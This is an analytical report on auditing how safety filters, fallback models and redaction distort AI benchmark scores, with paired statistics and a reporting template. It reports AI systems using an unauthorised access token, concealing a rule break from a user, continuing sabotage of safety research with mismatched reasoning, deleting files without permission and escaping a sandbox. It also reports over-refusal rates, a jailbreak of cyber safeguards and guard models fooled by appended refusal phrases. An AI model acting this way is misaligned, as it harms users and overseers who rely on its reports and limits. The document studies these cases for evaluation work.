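Some safety tests report only how often a model refuses. To check how informative that rate is, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran 21 open-weight models on four benchmarks. Two of those models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, also graded the responses, labelling each as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. Al Hasan and Biswas ran the models on their own hardware, so the results describe the models' behaviour and not a provider's filter.

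They measured over-refusal as the share of harmless prompts that a model declined, and harmful compliance as the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer. The correlation between the two across the 21 models was −0.032, or practically zero. These are five of the models on OR-Bench, a benchmark made up largely of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
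|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Airavata declined far more harmless prompts than Qwen and still gave many more unsafe answers, so reporting both rates is better than reporting refusals alone. But if the grader counts blocks as refusals, the two rates can't distinguish a model's refusals from a filter's blocks. Suppose someone put a filter in front of DeepSeek-R1-7B that blocked a random 11% of the harmless prompts and a random 99% of the harmful ones. Its over-refusal would rise to about 11% and its harmful compliance would fall to 0.3%. Those results would be almost identical to Llama-3-8B's, which were measured without a filter.

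Refusal rates also depend on the benchmark. Airavata declined 40.7% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts but only 1.6% of those in XSTest, a smaller benchmark that includes routine programming questions such as "How do I kill a Python process?" External filters may also react to words like "kill", so when these benchmarks are run on a commercial product, some of the apparent refusals are probably filter blocks.

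Al Hasan and Biswas found that the two graders' results had a correlation of 0.990 on over-refusal but only 0.356 on harmful compliance. One put the harmful compliance of Llama-3.1-8B at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. They disagreed mostly about partial help and answers with disclaimers. One of the researchers checked 50 disagreements and reported agreeing with the first grader in 47 and the second in 41. These figures can't both be correct if the graders disagreed in all 50 cases, because a human label could match only one of them each time. The check therefore doesn't show which grader to trust.

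### Broken answers and refusal phrases

A model can also score well or badly on safety because it has lost the ability to answer. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four small models on specific tasks and then gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts. After training on multiple-choice science questions, some models answered the unsafe prompts with a single letter too.

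Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. It flagged 6.8% of responses from Qwen-3-8B before the science training and 35.8% after. For the smaller Qwen-3-4B, the share rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the classifier mistook a loss of ability for a loss of safety. They recommend always measuring perplexity, a rough indicator of incoherent text, alongside safety. A response that a filter has cut off may be just as unfamiliar to a grader, so evaluators should read a sample of very short and incomplete responses before trusting the grader's labels.

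A single safety score can hide disagreement between measures. In one experiment, as a small Llama model was trained on general instructions, the share of its answers that Llama Guard flagged as harmful fell, but the share of unsafe requests it complied with, according to another classifier, rose. The model may have been giving more answers that were harmless, or the graders may have misjudged poorly written answers.

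Guard models, which are classifiers such as Llama Guard, can also make the opposite mistake of labelling harmful text as safe. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined a dataset used to train such models. Of its 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, 10,651 were refusals, all labelled "unharmful". A model trained on this data can learn to treat refusal phrases as a sign of safety, even when harmful text accompanies them.

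To test this, they added a short refusal phrase to harmful responses without removing any of the harmful text. This changed the verdict of WildGuard, a guard model trained on that dataset, from harmful to unharmful for 38% of the responses. It had originally caught only 67% of them, so it would now catch about 30%. Adding neutral sentences changed less than 1% of the verdicts. Two guards trained on more varied safe responses changed about 5% of their verdicts after a refusal phrase, close to their rates for neutral sentences. This fits the explanation that training data caused the problem, although the guards also differed in other ways.

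If Claude Opus takes over an answer partway through, fallback could accidentally produce a response with harmful text from Fable followed by a refusal from Opus. A guard model might then rate the whole response as safe. Nobody appears to have tested this, but Feng and colleagues found that refusal phrases in the middle or at the end of a response also changed verdicts. Evaluators can avoid the problem by splitting the response where the models changed and grading each part separately.

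Feng and colleagues reduced the error by suppressing a small set of components in the guard models. On their main test, the share of verdicts that changed fell from an average of 16.4% to 3.4% across seven guards, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Evaluators who can't modify their grader can instead add a refusal phrase to a few responses they know to be harmful and check whether the grades change.

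### Hidden and altered reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they answer or act, and this text can be the only evidence that they broke a rule knowingly. In one of Anthropic's audits, Mythos 5 found an access token belonging to another employee. It wrote in its reasoning that using the token was "ethically questionable", then used it anyway. Someone who saw only the commands would know that it had used the wrong token, but not that it had noticed the problem.

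The forum post *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a similar case. After an unexpected response from a tool, Gemini 3 broke an explicit rule in its system prompt and concealed this in its answer to the user. In its reasoning, the model recognized both the rule and an acceptable alternative, and discussed the concealment. A grader who saw only the final answer could easily have given it full marks. This is one agent in one setup, so it is weak evidence of how often the model does this.

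UK AISI had access to the full reasoning when it tested Mythos 5. It placed the model partway through a task in which earlier steps, written in advance, had already sabotaged AI safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% each for Opus 4.7 and 4.8. When Mythos 5 continued the sabotage and the earlier steps included reasoning, its own reasoning didn't match its output in 69% of cases. AISI treats this mismatch as a sign of covert behaviour, and couldn't have measured it from the outputs alone. However, AISI wrote the first acts of sabotage itself, so the model may never meet such a situation in real use.

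Evaluators can't always see a model's reasoning. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that Google stopped showing the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which developers had used to find where answers went wrong. Asking a model to write its reasoning in the answer isn't a reliable substitute, because Fable's filters can block such requests and the written reasoning may not match the hidden reasoning.

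Evaluators sometimes have good grounds for hiding a model's reasoning from the grader. To study destructive actions, Anthropic took real coding sessions in which Claude models had done things such as deleting files without permission, and cut each session off just before the destructive action. Several models then continued each session for up to eight actions. The grader saw their commands but not their reasoning or commentary. This stops a persuasive explanation from influencing the grader's judgment about damage, but the grader also can't reliably tell recklessness from an honest mistake.

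Training could also alter the reasoning before any evaluator sees it. Suppose a developer penalizes a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model may take fewer shortcuts, or it may take just as many and mention them less often. If it takes 100 shortcuts both before and after training, but the number it mentions drops from 90 to 30, an evaluator who counts only the mentioned ones would wrongly report that shortcuts fell by two-thirds.

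A training penalty of this kind would change what the model writes in the first place, so no fuller version would exist to recover. Redacting a finished transcript leaves the model unchanged, and an evaluator who has the original can restore what is missing. To detect the effect of a penalty, evaluators have to look at the model's actions, for example by checking its code for shortcuts and then seeing whether the reasoning mentions them.

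None of these cases measures how much a grader misses when it receives redacted or summarized reasoning. Someone with the full text could measure this by having the same grader score the same transcripts with the reasoning intact, with it summarized, and with it removed. The sample should include known cases of concealment, because a summary could preserve most of the reasoning and still leave out the one sentence that reveals intent. Even the full text has limits, since Anthropic found Mythos 5's reasoning harder to follow than that of earlier models.

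## Running and reporting a filter audit

A filter audit measures how much one privacy or safety layer changes a score. The evaluator runs the same items with the layer on and with it off, keeps everything else the same, and compares the results item by item. The steps, in order, are:

1. List every layer between the test and the final score, with its version and settings.
2. Write down the question and the rule for scoring blocked items.
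3. Run the same items with each layer on and off, changing one layer at a time.
4. Have people review a sample of the blocks or removals.
5. Break the results down by topic.
6. Publish the settings with the score, and repeat the audit after any filter change.

### Listing the layers and fixing the question

The list should cover everything from the source documents to the final average: the redaction tool, the harness, the app or API, the provider's filters, the fallback model, the retry settings, and any filter in front of the grader. It should include the harness because LatchBio found that changing the harness alone can nearly triple the share of blocked attempts. Providers can retune a filter without renaming the model, so evaluators should also record the date and time of each run and save the provider's documentation from that day.

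A filter audit needs a question specific enough to test, such as "How many points does the filter take off this model's accuracy on these 500 questions, through the API, with fallback off and blocks counted as wrong?" It also helps to decide in advance how large a loss would matter. For example, a one-point loss wouldn't change the decision of a buyer choosing between models that are ten points apart.

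The smallest loss worth detecting determines how many items the audit needs. If D is the share of items whose result changes between the two runs, and L is the true loss, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the loss is roughly:

n = 7.84 × (D − L²) / L²

If 10% of items change, detecting a four-point loss takes about 480 items, and a two-point loss about 1,950. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general formula that allows for repeated runs. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library for this kind of calculation and cites earlier research showing that standard language test sets are too small for many of the effects papers report as significant.

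### Changing one layer at a time

Turning off two layers at once shows only their combined effect. Before releasing Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic ran a behavioural audit of about 720 investigations per model with its filters in place. Fable 5.1 had all its classifiers and could fall back to an Opus model. Mythos 5.1 had no cyber classifiers and no fallback. Anthropic attributes Mythos's slightly higher rate of helping with cyberattacks to the missing classifiers, and some small declines in Fable's behaviour to the less well-behaved models that took over from it. Both explanations are plausible, but the systems differed in both classifiers and fallback. An additional run of Fable 5.1 with every classifier on and fallback off would have separated the effects.

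Layers can also interact. Suppose a model scores 80% with no filters, 76% with redaction alone, 70% with a safety filter alone, and 74% with both. Redaction lowers the score by four points on its own but raises it by four when the safety filter is on, perhaps because it removes the words that trigger the filter. An evaluator needs all four runs to see this. With many layers, testing every combination becomes impractical, so an evaluator can start from the normal setup and remove one layer at a time, then do one run with everything off.

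It's worth checking that each setting took effect. In UK AISI's Inspect framework, the option that turns on Claude's fallback works only through Anthropic's API. Inspect ignores it and gives a warning in batch mode and on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. An evaluator who missed the warning could compare two runs without fallback and conclude that fallback has no effect.

The runs should also alternate, with some items going through the filtered version first and others through the unfiltered version first. If all the filtered runs happen on Monday and all the unfiltered ones on Friday, any change the provider makes on Wednesday will look like an effect of the filter.

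### A comparison of 500 items

Suppose an evaluator runs 500 questions with a safety filter off and again with it on.

| | Right, filter on | Wrong, filter on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, filter off | 310 | 40 | 350 |
| Wrong, filter off | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 320 | 180 | 500 |

The score falls from 70% to 64%. This gap comes entirely from the 50 questions whose results differed between the two runs, and equals (40 − 10) / 500, or 6 points.

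To find the margin of error, the evaluator gives each question a difference of 1 if the model got it right only with the filter off, −1 if only with the filter on, and 0 otherwise. The standard error is the square root of the variance of these differences divided by the number of questions:

√(0.0966 / 500) = 0.0139, or 1.39 points

The 95% interval is 6 ± 1.96 × 1.39, or about 3.3 to 8.7 points.

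Someone who had only the two percentages would have to treat the runs as independent:

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 500) = 0.0297, or 2.97 points

The independent formula gives an interval of about 0.2 to 11.8 points, more than twice as wide, because it allows for the chance that one run got easier questions. That can't happen when both runs use the same questions.

McNemar's test checks whether chance alone could explain the 40-to-10 split. If the filter made no difference, each of the 50 changed questions would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The test statistic is (40 − 10)² / (40 + 10) = 18. Chance produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a split as uneven as 40 to 10 about once in 40,000 tries. When only a couple of dozen questions change, calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is better. Because the test doesn't measure the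 size of the loss, a report should give the interval too.

Anthropic's September system card reports only average scores for the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% over 660 trials, and Fable 5.1, with its filters on, scored 55.8% over 990. The loss is 5.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 9.9 if all trials are treated as independent. Results for each task would show whether the filter lowered scores slightly on many tasks or blocked a few completely, and might narrow the interval.

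### Answers that vary from run to run

A language model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If it gets a question right 70% of the time, two runs with no filter will give one right and one wrong answer 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Comparing a single run with the filter to a single run without it therefore can't prove that the filter changed any particular answer. This variation is also the most likely reason the model got 10 questions in the example right only with the filter on.

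Running the unfiltered version twice shows how much variation to expect by chance. Suppose the two runs disagree on 20 of the 500 questions, with each run getting 10 right that the other gets wrong. Chance would then explain about 10 of the 40 questions that the model got right only without the filter, and all 10 that it got right only with it. The filter probably accounts for the other 30 or so lost answers, so the estimated loss is still six points.

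More repeats give a more precise estimate. With five runs at each setting, the evaluator averages each question's five results per setting, subtracts one setting's average from the other's, and applies the same formula to the 500 differences. Treating the runs as 2,500 separate questions would make the interval too narrow, because results from the same question are correlated. The same problem arises when several questions share a passage. *evalci* handles both cases by resampling whole groups of related results instead of single answers.

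### Reviewing blocks by hand

The comparison measures how much the filter affects the results, but not whether its blocks were mistakes. To find that out, people have to read the blocked items, along with any files or tool output that the filter could see. Ideally, two reviewers independently decide whether each item is harmless, using a written definition. They should also read a sample of responses logged as ordinary answers, in case some came from a fallback model or stopped partway.

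If there are only a few dozen blocks, reviewers should read them all; for larger numbers, a random sample is enough. If 80 of 100 sampled blocks are harmless items, the 95% interval for the true share is about 71% to 87%. A sample of 400 with the same share of harmless items narrows the interval to about 76% to 84%. Because reading four times as many blocks only roughly halves the uncertainty, a sample of 100 to 200 is usually a sensible start.

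A review that finds no errors needs a different calculation. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a sample of 300 with no errors rules out an error rate above about 1%, with 95% confidence. It doesn't rule out a rate of 0.5%, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 22% of the time. In a log of 20,000 responses, a rate of 0.5% would mean 100 errors.

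| Error rate to rule out | Cases to check, with no errors found |
|---|---|
| 5% | 60 |
| 3% | 100 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.5% | 600 |

The same table also works for checking whether a redaction tool removes details that the test depends on. In both uses, the cases must be a random sample and reasonably independent. For example, 300 steps from ten agent tasks are much weaker evidence than one step from each of 300 tasks.

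### Breaking the results down by topic

Suppose 100 of the 500 questions in the example are about biology.

| Topic | Questions | Right only with filter off | Right only with filter on | Loss in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 100 | 30 | 1 | 29 | 20 to 38 |
| Everything else | 400 | 10 | 9 | 0.3 | −1.9 to 2.4 |

A biologist should expect to lose 29 points and most other users little or nothing, so the six-point average doesn't describe either group.

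Evaluators should choose the topics before the run, because it's easy to find an alarming subgroup by searching for one. With 20 topics and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone will produce about one false alarm. Holm's method, one of two corrections that *evalci* offers, sorts the results by p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme by chance). The smallest has to be below 0.05 / 20, the next below 0.05 / 19, and so on until one fails.

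### Testing redaction at several settings

Redaction tools usually have a strictness setting, so comparing scores with and without redaction at a single setting reveals only part of the tool's effect. Suppose a model scores 80% on the original documents, 79% after lenient redaction, 78% after moderate redaction and 60% after strict redaction. A team that tried only the moderate setting would conclude that redaction is harmless, while one that tried only the strict setting might abandon the test. Berg and colleagues compared five settings and found that mistaken removals can rise very steeply once a tool has caught most of the identifiers.

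Testing three or four settings and the original text is usually enough to show where the score starts to fall. At each setting, the evaluator should report the share of identifiers the tool missed, the share of needed details it removed, and the model's score. The people responsible for privacy can then choose the most lenient setting they consider safe. It's best to choose the setting on one batch of documents and measure the final drop in score on another, since the best of several results is partly due to luck.

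The paired method extends to more than two redaction settings. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests for any difference among several models that answered the same questions. The test also applies to one model run at several redaction settings, because the data have the same form. With only two settings, it is equivalent to the paired comparison above.

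### When the filter can't be switched off

Most evaluators can't turn off a provider's safety filter, but they can ask for an exemption or apply to a trusted access programme. In September, Anthropic described two such programmes. The Life Sciences Verification Program lets vetted professionals use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, but keeps all the model's other safeguards on. The Cyber Verification Program then covered some Opus and Sonnet models, with Mythos models to follow. Anthropic designed both for people working in those fields, so evaluators should ask whether benchmark testing qualifies. They should also get a written list of the filters still running.

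If the provider refuses, an evaluator can use the provider's own scores for the unfiltered model. This works only if the filtered and unfiltered tests are otherwise identical. Anthropic reports that the unfiltered Mythos 5 scored 67.1% on OfficeQA Pro, a set of questions about old US Treasury documents. Databricks, which created the benchmark, measured the filtered Fable 5 at 57.9%. However, Anthropic gave its model the documents as extracted text, while Databricks used images of the pages. Anthropic warns that OfficeQA scores depend heavily on choices like this, so the difference in format could account for the whole 9.2-point gap.

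When no suitable figure exists, the evaluator can publish the lowest and highest scores the model could have had, as explained earlier for unanswered items. Rewording blocked questions until they pass the filter is not an acceptable substitute, because it would be an attempt to evade a safeguard and would change the test.

### How Fable 5's scores went out of date

Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters three times in its first two months.

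| Date in 2026 | Change | Scores most likely to be out of date |
|---|---|---|
| June 11 | Visible fallback replaced the hidden safeguard on AI development | AI research and development |
| July 1 | New cybersecurity classifier | Coding, debugging and security |
| August 7 | Narrower biology filter | Biology, medicine and general science |

The July change followed a 19-day suspension. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government placed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its cyber safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

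Mercor then reran two benchmarks. Scores on its coding benchmark fell by about ten points, but scores on APEX-Agents, which tests professional services work, hardly changed (43.6% before and 43.3% after). The second result makes the first more convincing, because both scores would probably have fallen if Anthropic had damaged the model in general or Mercor had made a mistake in its setup. An audit should include items like those in APEX-Agents, which the filter is unlikely to affect.

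The August change had the opposite effect. Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It later rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable can now answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and help more with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to Opus 5.

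Anthropic says the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% "in our testing" across its products. It doesn't say how many requests it tested, where they came from, or how many still fell back. In its September announcement, Anthropic says instead that the filter fires 85% less often on *benign* requests about *elementary* biology and medicine. If this narrower claim is the right one, the reduction for all biology requests could be much smaller than 85%.

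The 85% drop in fallbacks can't be used to correct an old benchmark score. Vals AI gave Fable 55.56% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, when it counted fallback answers as failures. The filter had diverted about 40% of the questions. If fallbacks fell by 85% there too, about 6% of the questions would still be diverted and the score would be roughly 88%. But GPQA's questions are graduate-level, and many may resemble the research topics that the filter still blocks, in which case the score could have stayed close to 56%.

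Rerunning the same benchmark would settle this, but nobody appears to have published results from both before and after the August change. At the end of October, Vals AI's page for Fable 5 still listed its June update and a GPQA score with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Anthropic did rerun Fable 5 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in time for the September launch, but the benchmark's task files had also changed, so the old and new scores aren't comparable.

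The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from Artificial Analysis. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a score of 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects, with 9% of the questions falling back to Opus 4.8. In September, it listed the same model at 55.5%, without saying when or why the score changed. The narrower biology filter introduced on August 7 may have helped, but Artificial Analysis had upgraded its grader models the day before, which also raised scores slightly. A different fallback model or chance could also explain the 2.5-point rise.

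Evaluators can prepare for changes like these by rerunning a small, fixed set of items each month and after every announced filter update. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes a similar system for models that several companies host. Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on each company's service and reports each score as a percentage of the score from its own copy of the model. Evaluators can't host their own copy of Fable, but they can compare each month's share of blocked items with the previous month's and repeat the full audit if the share jumps.

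### Cost, confidentiality and safety

The most obvious objection to a filter audit is its cost. Artificial Analysis spent about $2,200 running Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, and puts the cost of Fable 5.1 at $3.76 per task across its main index. At that price, five runs of 500 tasks at each of two filter settings would cost nearly $19,000. A cheaper design runs everything once with the filter on, then reruns only the blocked items without it. For Humanity's Last Exam, that would have meant rerunning 9% of the questions for about $200. The evaluator should also rerun a random sample of unblocked items, because this design would otherwise miss a filter that weakens answers without blocking them. Reviewing 300 cases by hand, at three minutes each, takes one person 15 hours.

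Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle for some tests. When test questions are secret, evaluators can still publish the four counts from the paired table, which are enough for anyone to recalculate the loss and its interval. A second run through the same API, on the same data terms, also sends the provider nothing it hasn't already received. Medical records are harder to audit because the audit needs the original text as well as the redacted version. A hospital can run both versions through an open-weight model on its own computers, but redaction may affect that model differently from the commercial model the hospital wants to buy.

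Testing without safeguards also carries risks. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it) and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. In its own tests, Anthropic restricted the model's web tool after finding that a model could use public websites to run code outside the sandbox. An unfiltered agent should therefore have no access to real accounts or systems, and its transcripts should be stored with restricted access.

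These risks justify limiting an unfiltered run, but seldom cancelling the audit. A filter's mistakes are by definition blocks on harmless items, so evaluators can measure most of the distortion it causes using harmless items alone. They can leave the dangerous items to the provider or a government body such as UK AISI, and report a range for the part they didn't test.

### A one-page reporting template

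The International Network's best-practice document, described earlier, already tells evaluators to state whether safeguards were on or off. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, a study of how AI developers report safety tests, argues that readers should be able to check the "mitigation state" behind a claim, along with what the developer tested, what it compared the result with, and what remains uncertain.

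Anthropic's note on OfficeQA is a good short example. It names the API, says that the safety filters were active for Fable 5.1 but not for Mythos 5, and identifies the fallback model for each kind of block. It doesn't report how often a fallback happened.

When reports do give that number, it depends on the unit counted. In one of Anthropic's ProgramBench experiments, a fallback model completed at least one turn in 72% of attempts but completed under 1% of all turns. Artificial Analysis reported fallback in about 8% of tasks for Fable 5 and for about 4% of output tokens for Fable 5.1, so readers can't tell whether fallback became less common. Reports should always give the number of affected items, and can add the number of affected turns or tokens for long tasks.

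The template below is filled in for the invented audit of 500 questions, in which the filter blocked 38.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How many points does the provider's safety filter take off accuracy on these questions? |
| Model, access and dates | Model X, through the provider's API, November 3 to 5, 2026 |
| Layer tested | Biology and cyber filters, which the provider turned off for the comparison run |
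| Other layers | Same harness and prompt in all runs; no redaction, fallback or retries |
| Items and runs | 500 questions; two runs with the filter off, one with it on; scores use the first unfiltered run |
| Outcomes, filter on | 460 answered, 2 refused by the model, 38 blocked, 0 technical failures |
| Scores | Filter off: 70.0%. Filter on: 64.0% with blocks counted as wrong, 69.3% with blocks left out |
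| Paired counts | 310 right in both, 40 only with filter off, 10 only with filter on, 140 in neither |
| Loss | 6.0 points (95% interval 3.3 to 8.7) |
| By topic | Biology 29 points; everything else 0.3 points |
| Hand review | All 38 blocks: 35 harmless, 3 dangerous. 300 other responses: no hidden blocks |
| Grader | A program that matches answer letters, with no filter of its own |
| Redaction, if used | Tool, version, settings tested, identifiers missed, needed details removed |
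| Known gaps | One filtered run only; English questions only |
| Repeat the audit | After any change to the model or filter, and by May 2027 |

### Signs that a published score needs an audit

- **The report gives a model name but not the app or API, the date and the fallback setting.** The same applies when one column of a table combines a filtered and an unfiltered version, as a summary table in Anthropic's September card does.
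- **The test covers biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or AI development, but the report doesn't say how many items the model answered itself.**
- **One topic has a score near zero, or a new model does worse than an older one from the same developer.** A sudden drop after a relaunch is another reason to check.
- **The score is older than the latest filter change.** Any score for Fable 5 on medical questions from before August 7 falls into this group.
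- **The evaluators couldn't tell which model had answered.** Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 take two* (2026) reports that the security company saw no fallback while testing Fable in the coding tool Cursor, but hadn't tested its ability to detect one well enough to be certain.
- **The test uses redacted documents, and the report gives only the redaction tool's overall accuracy or F1 score.** Neither figure shows whether the answers survived.
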